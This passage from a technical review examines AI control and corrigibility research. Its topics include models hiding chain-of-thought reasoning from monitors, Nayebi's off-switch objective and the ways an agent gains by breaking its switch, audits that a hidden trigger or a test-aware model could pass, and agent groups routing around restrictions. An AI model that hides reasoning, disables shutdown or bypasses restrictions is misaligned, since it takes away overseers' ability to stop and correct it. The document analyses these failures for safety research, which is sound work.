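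Recent models are also better at leaving things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they do this less reliably over very long texts. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated the lack of such control as a safeguard. The institute's tests gave models explicit instructions, so they don't show how often a model would hide its reasoning in ordinary use.

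In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues traced both changes to how developers build models. Models that predict text better, or that have certain architectural changes, can reason more without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can give models more control over what they write. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect measures of monitorability, but conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

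With a less reliable monitor, staying vigilant can mean stopping more migrations that would have gone well. Suppose again that 40% of migrations corrupt the records, and that a monitor raises the alarm in 90% of those cases and never raises a false one. When there is no alarm, letting the migration run is worth about 8 points on average, so the person on duty can safely leave it alone. If the monitor instead caught fewer than 25% of the bad migrations, letting a migration run when there is no alarm would lose points on average. To stay vigilant, she would then have to stop every migration, including the 60% that would have gone well.

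## Switch access as a term in the agent's objective, and what can be verified

Designers can't build a person's vigilance into an agent, but they can give the agent a reason to wait for that person and to leave the off switch alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, makes both part of the agent's objective.

Nayebi posted a first version in July 2025 and published a revised version in workshop proceedings in February 2026. The definitions below come from the revised version unless otherwise noted, and the proofs come from the first version's appendix.

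### Five terms in order of priority

The setting is the off-switch game in which each side may know things the other doesn't. The agent again chooses between acting without approval, switching itself off and waiting for the person's decision, and it can also send messages. Its score is

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

where the weights α₁ to α₅ are positive and each is smaller than the one before.

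| Term | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deference, U₁ | Whether the agent waits for the person | +1 if it waits, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off |
| Switch access, U₂ | How much the agent's move changes the chance that the switch works | −1 to 0 |
| Truthfulness, U₃ | Whether every message is true | +1 if so, −1 if not |
| Caution, U₄ | How much the move changes a set of auxiliary rewards, as in attainable utility preservation | −1 to 0 |
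| Task, U₅ | How useful the result is | −B to B |

Let F(s) be 1 if the switch works in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The switch works if a press, after the agent has waited, leads to a state in which the agent is off. Then

U₂ = −|E₀[F] − E₁[F]|,

where E₀ is the expected value at the next step if the agent does nothing, and E₁ is the expected value after its actual move and the person's reply. If the switch would certainly have worked and the agent's move leaves a 30% chance that it won't, U₂ is −0.3. In the migration example, unplugging the channel at START scores −1 and choosing SLOW scores 0.

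For the caution term, Nayebi suggests an auxiliary reward for the chance that something outside the agent can switch it off within a given number of steps. Another auxiliary reward equals 1 as long as the five terms in the agent's objective and their weights stay the same. This discourages the agent from rewriting its own values, but it would also penalise the agent for installing an update its developers have approved. The framework therefore protects people's ability to stop the agent better than their ability to correct it.

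### How large the weights have to be

Ranking the weights isn't enough, because several lower terms could together outweigh a higher one. Nayebi sets three conditions:

- for deference, α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅;
- for truthfulness, α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅;
- for caution, α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the size of the mildest caution penalty other than zero.

Suppose B and c are both 1 and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. An agent that acts without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, even if it is truthful, has no side effects and does the task perfectly. An agent that waits scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if it lies, has the worst possible side effects and does the task as badly as possible. So waiting is better by at least 1 point. Similarly, an agent that waits gains at least 3 points by telling the truth instead of lying, and at least 1 point by avoiding side effects.

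This result doesn't depend on what the person knows or how often they err, whereas in earlier versions of the game an agent could defer less to a person who made more mistakes or had more information. The limit B on the task term is essential. In slides for a January 2026 talk, Nayebi criticises earlier penalty schemes because an unrestricted task reward can outweigh any finite penalty.

Nayebi also shows how much error is tolerable in a single decision. The safety margins in the example are 1, 3 and 1 points, as just calculated. If the agent's learned score is never off by more than 0.001, and its plan falls short of the best by at most 0.001, the combined error is at most 0.001 + 4 × 0.001 = 0.005. The chance that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has a side effect is then at most 0.005 × (1/1 + 1/3 + 1/1), or about 1.2%. Few proposals for corrigibility include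 a formula like this, which designers can use to see which margin to widen.

The drawback is that the agent needs approval for everything it does. An agent that acts every five seconds would request approval 17,280 times a day, and few people would stay vigilant. Nayebi gives an example in which the action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1, and the person approves everything. The agent is perfectly corrigible, but the result is −2. If the person is vigilant and shutting down does no harm on average, the expected result of a single decision isn't negative, by Carey and Everitt's theorem.

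The agent may also do very little. The condition for caution makes even the mildest side effect outweigh the whole range of the task term, so the agent would propose something useless rather than do valuable work that changes any auxiliary reward. If the mildest penalty is 0.01, α₄ must be more than 200 times Bα₅. Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up or ignoring those below a threshold. Designers would still have to choose auxiliary rewards that the task doesn't affect, and the fewer they choose, the less the term protects. Hudson wrote in 2026 that the literature contained no goals that were both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives.

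### A definition under which every switch works

In the July 2025 version, the switch-access term could never detect a broken switch. Nayebi defined the shutdown states as all the states that result when the agent switches itself off, or when it waits and a person presses the switch. The switch counted as working if a press led to a shutdown state. Since the definition made any state resulting from a press a shutdown state, the switch always counted as working.

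In the migration example, a press in LOCKED leaves the agent in LOCKED, still running. LOCKED is therefore the result of a press, which makes it a shutdown state, so F(LOCKED) is 1. The same reasoning gives F a value of 1 in every state, so

U₂ = −|1 − 1| = 0,

whatever the agent does to the channel.

The fix is to define the target without mentioning the switch. The revised version adds an on/off variable to the state and defines the shutdown states as those in which this variable is off. It also requires an agent that is off to stay off. A press in LOCKED now leaves the agent on, so F(LOCKED) is 0, and unplugging the channel at START scores −1. Designers could catch this kind of mistake by evaluating the formula in a state where they know the switch is broken.

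The circular definition did not affect the proof of the main theorem, because the proof never uses the switch-access term and none of the three conditions contains α₂. The proof has the agent wait and assumes that waiting never disables the switch. However, an agent can wait for approval of an action that disables it. If the migration agent proposes to unplug the channel and the person agrees, the agent has deferred but the switch is disabled. To allow for this, the condition for deference would need an extra ½α₂ on the right-hand side. In the example, α₁ would then have to be above 9 instead of 6.5.

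With the repaired definition, the switch-access term influences what the agent proposes. A plan that unplugs the channel loses 5 points on that term and can gain back at most 2 on the task term, so the agent proposes the slow route.

### Losses the term does not count

The term covers only the next step. Suppose that at START the agent proposes the irrevocable switch to the new server and the person approves. The channel still works in the next state, LAST CALL, so U₂ is 0. One step later the old server wipes itself, but it would have done so even if the agent had done nothing in LAST CALL, so U₂ is 0 again and the agent loses the channel without a penalty. The kernel for forceable stops excludes LAST CALL because the procedure for computing it traces the later consequences of each state. Designers could combine the two methods by setting F to 1 only inside the kernel.

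Like attainable utility preservation, the formula penalises repairs. Reconnecting a loose cable in DETACHED raises F from 0 to 1 and scores −1, the same as cutting it. Nayebi wants the agent to preserve access to the switch without accumulating more, which avoids some of the dangers of an agent that protects its button too eagerly. But the 2015 criteria call for repairs, and penalising only decreases in F would permit them.

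The truthfulness term has a similar gap. An agent that sends no messages has told no lies, so it scores +1 even if it has switched off the dashboard. True but misleading messages also pass, and Nayebi relies on the caution term to block those that would lead to irreversible results.

In the terms of the migration example, the stop in this game is honoured but not forceable. The person can reply only if the agent chooses to wait, and the theorem shows that an agent with the right weights will wait.

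### Why the guarantee needs a short-sighted agent

Over many steps, the agent adds up its scores with a discount factor γ. Waiting now may change everything that happens later, so the immediate gain from waiting has to exceed the largest possible loss afterwards. Let M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. The agent's score in one step always lies between −M and M. Each later score can change by at most 2M, and with discounting these changes add up to at most

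D = 2Mγ / (1 − γ).

Nayebi requires all three safety margins to be larger than D.

The margin for caution is cα₄ − 2Bα₅. Since c is at most 1, this is less than α₄. M is more than 4α₄, because α₁, α₂ and α₃ are all larger than α₄. The requirement therefore implies

α₄ > 8α₄γ / (1 − γ),

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. The July 2025 version put the limit at 1/3 when c is 1, reasoning that designers could raise α₄. But they would then have to raise the three weights above it too, which increases D.

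Requiring the margin for deference, 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, to exceed D lowers the limit on γ further. It means α₁ must be more than α₃ + ½α₄ + ½D. Since α₄ is larger than D, so are α₂ and α₃, and α₁ must therefore be more than 2D. That makes M more than 5D, which is possible only if γ is below 1/11. At γ = 1/11, a reward ten steps away counts for about one 26-billionth of an immediate one, so the agent could hardly plan a migration. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger, but clipping the task reward doesn't help, because the limit follows from the four safety weights alone.

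The limit on γ matters because an agent that looks further ahead can gain by breaking the switch. Suppose the agent in the migration example has the weights above, γ is 0.9, and it expects a press at START. If it waits, it earns 7 points for deference and nothing after the shutdown, because the deference term is 0 when the agent makes no move. If it unplugs the channel without asking, it loses 7 points for deference, 5 for switch access and up to 3 for caution. It can then earn 7 points at every later step by asking for approval, even though a press no longer does anything. With discounting, those later points add up to 63 over a long run. Breaking the switch is therefore worth at least 48 points, compared with 7 for accepting the shutdown.

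Like any agent rewarded for staying on, this one has an incentive to avoid shutdown, though here the reward is for deference. Designers could remove this particular incentive by continuing to award the deference score after a shutdown that people ordered. They could also apply the safety terms as a filter at every step instead of adding them to the task reward, so that the agent pursues its task using only the actions that pass. The agent could then plan any number of steps ahead, but the safety terms would be a constraint instead of part of the objective, and the designers would need a new proof.

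Nayebi argues for separate terms with a theorem that no single reward can meet all five formal requirements of 2015 in every environment, if some environments let the agent replace its reward with a constant more than twice as high. The revised version says that the gaps between the weights avoid this problem. However, the agent still maximises one number, the weighted sum, so if it could replace the whole sum in the same way, it would have the same reason to do so. Designers have to prevent that by other means.

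### Small errors over many steps

Nayebi also proves a bound on the chance that an imperfect agent fails at some point during a run of T steps. It is the combined error, divided by what remains of the margins after subtracting D, and multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

With γ at 1/11 and ten steps, this factor is about 2.6 billion. Keeping the bound below 1% would require a combined error of less than about four trillionths of the smallest remaining margin. A smaller γ leaves more of the margins but makes the factor larger.

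A better proof couldn't remove this problem entirely, because the theorem assumes only that the agent's total discounted score is close to the maximum. When γ is this small, the tenth step contributes almost nothing to that total, so an agent can score extremely close to the maximum and still break its switch at that step. Designers would need to know that the agent chooses well at every step, which is a stronger condition.

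The guarantee that people benefit over many steps is weaker still. It requires the task to have its maximum possible value, B, at every step as long as the agent hasn't failed. Even then, the formula for the permitted error gives zero, because the proof subtracts the highest value that an immediate shutdown could have, which cancels the whole benefit. If shutting down is worth 0, as in Carey and Everitt's chatbot example, the same argument gives a useful bound.

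### The meter of lost control

People can also lose control gradually. Nayebi represents this with a meter L that runs from 0, when they have full control, to 1, when they have none. Each action raises L by the risk that the designers assign to it, plus random noise that averages zero. The agent counts as corrigible only if each action it takes raises the expected value of L no more than doing nothing would.

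Nayebi proves that if the agent doesn't fail in any of the ways described above, the probability that L passes a threshold λ within T steps is at most

exp(−λ² / (2T)).

For a threshold of 1, the bound is 0.61 after one step, 0.95 after ten and 0.995 after 100. Nayebi points out that it is always below 1, but a company learns almost nothing from knowing only that its chance of losing control is at most 99.5%.

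The same assumptions allow a much better bound. If a quantity can't fall below zero and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. A meter that starts at 0.01 would therefore have at most a 1% chance of reaching 1, however long the agent runs.

Nayebi's meter, however, starts at 0, so by the same rule it could never move. Doing nothing has a risk of zero, so the condition on the agent's actions allows only those that the designers have rated at exactly zero risk. The agent couldn't restart the stop channel at a risk of 0.5%, even if people would accept that risk. The model therefore rules out any gradual loss of control in advance, and its result is meaningful only if the designers' risk ratings are right. A limit on the total risk over the run would be more realistic.

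### Why no procedure can check every agent

All these guarantees assume that the agent still has its five terms. Any agent it creates must inherit them, and Nayebi builds this requirement into the action of creating one. But an intruder could overwrite the terms, so Nayebi asks whether an auditor could determine if an arbitrary agent will ever break corrigibility.

No procedure can do this for every agent. The proof uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program. Now suppose somebody had a procedure that could always determine whether an agent will ever break corrigibility. To find out whether a program P finishes, they could:

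1. build an agent that runs P and does nothing else unless P finishes;
2. have the agent disable its off switch if P finishes;
3. apply the procedure to this agent.

The agent breaks corrigibility exactly if P finishes, so the procedure would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, an agent might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture about whole numbers and unplug its stop channel if it finds one. An auditor would have to prove the conjecture to know that the agent will never unplug the channel. If the agent does unplug it, the auditor can see that happen, but however long the agent runs without doing so, the auditor can't rule out that it will later. Nayebi extends the result to auditors who can use the transcripts of current oversight methods, such as debates between AI systems.

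The theorem doesn't imply that any particular agent is impossible to check. The migration agent, for example, has seven states, and a short calculation covers everything it can do. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar impossibility result and concludes that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe, instead of verifying arbitrary systems afterwards.

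Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the input has a fixed length of L bits, an auditor could in principle check all 2ᴸ possible inputs. This no longer works if the network runs in a loop that ends only when it produces a certain output, as many agents do. A counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps makes the check possible in principle again. They recommend that a system always end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, so that specialists can examine each of them. They also describe a filter that replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one, but defining "unacceptable" is difficult.

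Nayebi's framework also restricts the class of agents by specifying their objective. To use this restriction, an auditor would have to establish that a trained model has that objective. In the July 2025 version, Nayebi called the framework "implementable" and suggested, for example, measuring deference by the probability a language model assigns to a stop signal. In the revised version, Nayebi drops the word "implementable" and states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi reports no experiments in either version.

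### Checking a limited number of steps

Nayebi instead proposes checking only the next H steps, much as people testing models for dangerous behaviour examine conversations of limited length. The agent counts as safe if its probability of breaking corrigibility within H steps is exactly zero. Nayebi claims that an auditor using random numbers can decide this efficiently, and that the audit can show whether the agent is safe without revealing anything else, including the model's weights and users' data.

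Limiting the number of steps avoids the halting problem, because the auditor only needs to know whether P finishes within the limit and can find out by running it. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, one run is enough.

When chance is involved, the auditor has to consider every way the run could go. In the July 2025 proof, the auditor simulates many runs, adds random noise to each result for privacy, and declares the agent safe if the resulting average failure rate is below one quarter. An agent that unplugs its channel in 10% of runs would almost always pass. The method therefore works only if every agent either never fails or fails often.

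Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. An agent could give random values to the 40 yes-or-no variables in a logical formula and unplug its channel only if those values make the formula true. Its probability of failure is zero exactly when no combination of values works. An efficient test for zero probability would therefore also test efficiently whether any given formula can be made true. Most computer scientists believe no such test exists, even one that uses random numbers. If exactly one combination works, the agent fails about once in 1.1 trillion runs. An intruder could hide a trigger of this kind, such as a 40-digit binary code that makes the agent unplug the channel.

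The claim about secrecy is also stronger than the proof supports. The auditor in the proof runs the test alone and receives no messages from the developer. The test reveals nothing beyond what the auditor could already compute, but the auditor can't run it without the agent. A developer who wants to keep the weights secret would have to let the auditor run the test on the developer's machines or use other cryptographic methods.

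### What a clean test record is worth

If an agent fails with probability p in each run, the probability that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 runs, this is 5% when p is about 0.1%. After 3,000 runs without a failure, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. An agent with that rate would still fail about 100 times in 100,000 runs. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and no number of runs would lower it to zero.

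These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass all three million runs. A limit of 0.1% may be good enough for a failure that people could survive and correct, but losing the last way to stop an agent is not such a failure.

Nayebi recommends repeating the audits, since each covers only a limited period. But an agent can pass an audit of 1,000 steps and then wipe its stop channel at step 1,001, before the next audit begins. Auditors could guard against this by also requiring the agent to end each period inside the kernel for forceable stops. To check this, they would need a model of what the agent can do next, because a record of its past actions doesn't show whether it has started a countdown that nobody can cancel.

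## Groups of agents that learn their way around a restriction

A model of what an agent can do next goes out of date when the agent learns something new. In a group, agents also pass on what they learn, so people can lose a means of control even though no agent has broken a rule. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes reversible multi-agent systems, which are groups of agents that keep improving while an authorised supervisor can still take specific abilities away from them. The paper is a research agenda from November 2026 and contains no experiments.

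Control over each agent doesn't guarantee control over the group. An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it eventually learns is equally good whether or not people interrupt it during training. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) pointed out that a group of self-driving cars can lack this property even if each car has it on its own, because the cars also learn from each other's behaviour, which interruptions change.

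### A closed region that deliveries still reach

Han and Boyle's main example is a group of agents that runs deliveries. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first, every delivery needs a fresh route. If a region floods, the supervisor can close it by withholding routes into the area while deliveries continue elsewhere.

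Over time, checkers save verified routes to reuse, and repair agents learn to restore failed relays. Deliveries get faster and still follow the rules. But the next time the supervisor withholds routes into a region, a checker passes an old plan through a repaired relay to a dispatcher, and a vehicle sets off. Every agent has stayed within its role, because the original design treats a plan as valid once a checker has verified it. Han and Boyle call the restriction operable but ineffective, because the supervisor can still withhold routes but doing so no longer closes the region.

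The company could have prevented this with a dispatch gate, installed and tested before the agents learned to reuse plans. The gate sends out a vehicle only if the request carries a current authorisation for the region, so checkers may keep their old plans but can't use them to send out vehicles without one. The group performs equally well with or without the gate in routine operation, so the company would notice the difference only when it tried to close a region.

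The group first needed fresh routes to deliver, but it can now deliver using retained plans and repaired relays, so withholding fresh routes no longer removes that ability. The gate controls the authority to dispatch, which better planning doesn't replace. Han and Boyle admit that a gate is easy to add once somebody knows about the bypass, and that the hard part is knowing about it in advance.

Existing agents have some of these weaknesses. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems for agents and found that none enforced the revocation of an old policy by default. *Always-On Agents* found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions in the works it surveyed, but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes checking an agent's authorisation at the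 moment its action takes effect, much as the dispatch gate does. The five models tested in that paper mostly went ahead without authorisation when nothing alerted them that an approval had lapsed, even if they could have looked up the change.

### A ceiling on risk and a floor under service

Han and Boyle's formal condition starts from the group's history h, which includes what the agents currently remember and which powers they have delegated. For each intervention J that the authorised supervisor could make in time, it uses two numbers:

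- Riskₕ(J) is the worst-case probability that a specified prohibited effect occurs within a fixed period, given every adaptation, repair and form of cooperation that the designers have declared possible.
- Serviceₕ(J) is the amount of useful work the group still does under the intervention.

The designers set a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u. The feasible set is then

Fₕ = {J : Riskₕ(J) ≤ ε and Serviceₕ(J) ≥ u}.

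The group's growth preserves intervention if this set contains at least one intervention at every step.

The following figures are invented. The prohibited effect is a vehicle entering a closed region within a day, and its ceiling is 2%. Service is the share of normal deliveries that still reach other regions, and its floor is 80%.

| Intervention | Risk before learning | Service before learning | Risk after learning | Service after learning |
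|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 1% | 95% | 40% | 97% |
| Close the dispatch gate to the region | 1.5% | 85% | 1.5% | 90% |
| Stop every vehicle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before the agents learn, there are two feasible options: withholding routes and closing the gate. After they learn, withholding routes exceeds the ceiling, so only closing the gate remains feasible. If the company never installed a gate, withholding routes is the only feasible option before learning, and no feasible option remains afterward.

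Stopping every vehicle is never in the set, because it fails any service floor above zero. Without the floor, a group would count as reversible whenever people could switch it off, no matter how little control they had over what it did while running.

The risk figures can be wrong if the list of declared adaptations is incomplete. If the designers didn't think of retained plans, they would still calculate a 1% risk for withholding routes after the real figure had risen to 40%. The condition also covers only the effects the designers specify. Han and Boyle want the definition of the prohibited effect fixed before testing begins, so that developers can't make a design look safe by narrowing it.

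Some effects may be impossible to prohibit without losing the service. For example, if the only road to most customers runs through the closed region, no intervention can meet both limits. Han and Boyle want theorists to identify such cases, starting with models small enough that they can list every dependency.

### Keeping an effective intervention instead of a particular switch

Nayebi's switch-access term protects one off switch. Han and Boyle instead allow a company to retire any mechanism, as long as another effective one has taken over. In the migration example, the company could set up and test a second stop channel on the new server. Wiping the old server would then destroy the first channel but leave people able to halt the agent.

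The kernel for forceable stops would also permit this, since it doesn't require people to use a particular channel. Han and Boyle trace their condition partly to viability theory, the source of the kernel, but their condition has a different aim. In the delivery example without a gate, the feasible set is empty, yet the supervisor can still force every vehicle to stop. Conversely, a gate could keep one region closed in a group that nobody can halt as a whole.

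A company would probably want both a complete stop and a narrow restriction. A complete stop also works against harms that nobody listed, but people may hesitate to use it if the same vehicles deliver medicine. A narrow restriction disrupts less, so a supervisor is more likely to use it in time.

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, make a related argument for single AI systems. They define controllability as a system's ability to remain reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable and constrainable, without losing its ordinary usefulness when nobody is intervening. They require five properties:

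- authority, so that control signals outrank the task;
- interruptibility, so that a stop comes in time and the system can't continue by another route;
- enforceability while the system is running, instead of mere encouragement during training;
- persistence, so that the system doesn't forget or bypass a restriction;
- auditability, so that people can inspect what happened.

In their tests, agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to the forbidden goal, and added safeguards made little difference. Their definition protects usefulness only while no control signal is active. Han and Boyle's service floor is harder to achieve because it applies while the restriction is in force.

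### When the records cannot justify confidence

An intervention can work without anyone having good reason to believe that it will. Han and Boyle call an intervention effective if it belongs to the feasible set for the group's actual history, and justified if it belongs to the feasible set for every history that fits the records and is possible under a declared model. If the model includes the true history, every justified intervention is effective, but an effective one may not be justified.

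Suppose the records don't show whether a dispatcher has delegated its authority. The gate's risk is 1.5% if it hasn't and 12% if it has, because the delegate can bypass the gate. The gate may work well, but with a 2% ceiling the supervisor isn't justified in relying on it, because the records don't rule out the higher risk.

Even when the feasible set is non-empty, the supervisor also may not know which intervention to choose. Suppose the old plans are at one of two depots, each with its own gate, and there is time to close only one gate. Closing the right one would work, so an effective intervention exists. But if the supervisor can't tell from the records which depot has the plans, neither choice is justified.

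A system's correct answer can hide a failure in one of its steps. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) describes agents choosing between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports supported BETA, with a weight of 2 each. Two reports supported DELTA, with a weight of 3 each, but both were copies of one news story, which the rules said to count only once. BETA should have won by 4 to 3. The step that admits evidence wrongly counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by 6 to 4. The agent that combined the reports noticed the duplication and answered BETA anyway.

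Han deliberately broke the rules for admitting evidence in 72 experimental runs, and the groups still answered correctly in 43 of them. A language model asked to find various kinds of broken mechanisms identified 26% of them from the groups' public outputs and 63% from their internal records. Han therefore wants each possible violation classified as supported by the records, ruled out by them or unknown. Deleting records can then change a definite verdict to "unknown" but can never reverse it.

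Poor records also make restrictions more disruptive. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that without complete records of which agent started which task, a shutdown may interrupt unrelated work. In Han and Boyle's terms, missing records can cause an intervention to fall below the service floor.

The proposed remedy is a "revocability record" for each restriction. It lists which effects the restriction blocks, which adaptations it allows for, what evidence supports it, what service must continue and which events call for a new check. For the dispatch gate, any new relay or delegation of dispatch authority calls for a new check. Developers would consult the record before each update. If evidence is missing, the supervisor can add monitoring, claim less or fall back on another restriction that the evidence justifies. The agents' own reports about who holds authority aren't enough, since the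 restriction is meant to bind those agents.

### Handing control over before the old mechanism fails

A mechanism can stop constraining agents because they no longer need it. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, tested rules that help groups use information, such as keeping a shared record up to date. DeepSeek V3.2 benefited greatly from such rules, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from them in three test settings because it could do the same work from the raw information. A developer might reasonably remove a rule that no longer improves results, but doing so may also remove a point where a supervisor could intervene.

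Han and Boyle therefore propose handing control over in a fixed order:

1. Test that the replacement blocks the prohibited effect and keeps the required service.
2. Give the supervisor the right to use it, and transfer any restriction already in force.
3. Retire the old mechanism only once the switch leaves no gap.

In related security research, *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a protocol that transfers authority in a single step when an agent is replaced, splits into several or returns to an earlier version. The protocol works only if every relevant action passes through a mediator. Han and Boyle add that the supervisor must check whether the intervention still works once agents have found new ways to produce the restricted effect.

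Repairs can undo a restriction by accident. If the supervisor cuts a relay to stop deliveries, a repair agent detects only a broken link and may build a new one. Han and Boyle suggest letting repair agents propose changes but not deploy them. A separate process, which the agents can't modify, would deploy a repair only if the current authority approves it and the risk and service limits still hold. This protects the restriction but slows repairs, including unrelated ones.

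To test these ideas, Han and Boyle suggest making several copies of a group with the same history, letting the copies keep different information and delegate in different ways, and then giving every copy the same order to close a region. Researchers could measure how often vehicles still entered the region and how many other deliveries continued, both during the closure and after reopening. Finding no difference between the copies would also be useful, because it could mean that a simple gate is enough.

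### Less evidence to stop than to restart

Han and Boyle argue that stopping should require less evidence than restarting. Suppose closing a safe region for a day loses 1 point, and leaving a dangerous one open loses 49. Closing is better when the chance of danger is above 2%, since 0.02 × 49 = 0.98 × 1. The supervisor must therefore be at least 98% sure that a closed region is safe before reopening it.

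The difference depends on these losses. If the closure also cuts off a hospital and loses 49 points, the threshold is 50% in both directions. Han and Boyle therefore limit their proposal to restrictions approved in advance for a specific risk. These would take effect at once and be reviewed afterwards, while restoring service would require new evidence and independent approval.

When the region reopens and the group restarts, it can reuse trustworthy knowledge of the region's roads but should reject approvals issued before the closure. The supervisor must still be able to close the region again. If no restart meets these conditions, Han and Boyle accept continued restriction or a complete shutdown, even though a shutdown would not meet the service floor.

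Perez describes a similar real case. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it had no way to apply the order selectively and withdrew the models from everyone. Although the order came with little public evidence, Anthropic had to train a classifier to block the demonstrated way around the models' safeguards before it could restore access, which it did in stages ending on 1 July.

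### Who sets the limits

The ceiling and the floor determine whether a group counts as reversible. In the invented example, raising the floor from 80% to 92% empties the feasible set after learning, although the agents and the gate are unchanged. Raising the ceiling to 40% would make withholding routes count as effective again, even though vehicles could still enter the closed region four times out of ten.

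Han and Boyle say that these limits need an explicit owner because the limits determine whose risk and whose service count, but don't say who the owner should be. A delivery company would want a high floor because it earns money from deliveries, while people in the flooded region would prefer a low ceiling. If the company sets both numbers, it can rule out any restriction that would cost it much business. Li and colleagues likewise list who may interrupt a system among the unsolved problems of stronger control.

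Someone also needs to be responsible for updates. An update that lets dispatchers delegate their authority, for example, would speed up deliveries but could let delegates bypass the gate. Han and Boyle argue that permission to speed up deliveries shouldn't implicitly include permission to give up that control. They also want researchers to study whether people would truthfully report that an update had weakened a restriction, since those who gain from the update may not bear the risk.

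Assigning rights isn't enough if people lack the means to use them. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. For informational, economic and societal harms, people mostly lacked legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and agentic systems, they mostly lacked the technical ability to stop the system.

### When nobody administers every agent

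In the cases so far, one supervisor has had power over the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, distinguishes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In each successive situation, a single organisation can apply fewer of the controls.

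Suppose five companies deliver to the same region, and each has a gate with a 1.5% risk of letting a vehicle in. Each company meets the 2% ceiling, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle gets in is 1 − 0.985⁵, or about 7.3%. To keep the combined risk below 2%, each company would have to keep its own below about 0.4%. Somebody would have to set and check that stricter limit, and no company has the authority to impose it on the others.

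If a sixth company has no gate, the other five can hand it their deliveries, and their gates no longer close the region. A shared agreement could require every participant to have a gate, but in an open environment nobody can require the sixth company to join. A company also can't reverse what its agents have already done elsewhere. *Safe AI Evaluation* notes that a shutdown affects only activity still under the evaluator's control and may not undo a change to another organisation's system.

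Han and Boyle do not settle which partial restrictions would together control the whole group. Agrawal and colleagues, whose two advertising agents bypassed a single manager, expect greater difficulties when several people or organisations each direct their own agents. These people or organisations may also disagree about whether to close the region.

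## Robot arms and the last step at which intervention still works

An intervention can come too late even when one person has undisputed authority over a machine. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured when this happens with simulated robot arms by going back to saved points in failed runs and testing whether anything could still have rescued the run.

"Recoverable" here means that the arm can still finish its task. The target state is a completed task, whereas in most of the earlier cases it was a halt.

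### Restarting failed runs from saved checkpoints

Two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled the arms by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each run lasted at most 220 steps. Of 1,562 runs, 262 failed, all because they ran out of time. The simulator saved the complete state of the arm and its surroundings every 8 or 10 steps.

The researchers restarted the runs from these checkpoints many times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and compared two interventions:

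- The model simply continues.
- The arm first follows a fixed script, and then the model continues. The arm freezes, lowers and opens its gripper if the gripper was closed, and pulls back. This takes 20 or 30 steps.

For a checkpoint at step t, let

V(t) = max over a of Pr(success within the remaining 220 − t steps | intervention a).

A checkpoint is recoverable if the probability V(t) is at least τ, set at 0.5. The last recoverable state is the latest checkpoint that meets this threshold. As with an honoured stop, the probability depends on the agent's actual policy, so it would not hold for a policy that worked against the intervention.

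The researchers estimated each probability cautiously from 4 restarts, or 16 when the result was close to the threshold. Passing required at least 3 successes out of 4, or 10 out of 16. When they repeated the analysis for 20 failures with 32 restarts at every checkpoint, fewer than 2% of the verdicts changed.

### Recoverable by which intervention

OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times on a set of tasks with altered conditions, such as sensor noise. If the model continued, only 14 of these failures had a recoverable checkpoint, and the median last recoverable checkpoint was at step 44. With the script, 33 failures had one, and the median was step 64. One other failure was recoverable only by continuing, and neither intervention could rescue the remaining 32.

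For the 13 failures that either intervention could have rescued, the script moved the last recoverable state by a median of 40 steps. It came later in 11 cases and earlier in two. In other conditions, the script was no help or made matters worse:

| Model and condition | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, altered tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
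| π0.5, altered tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
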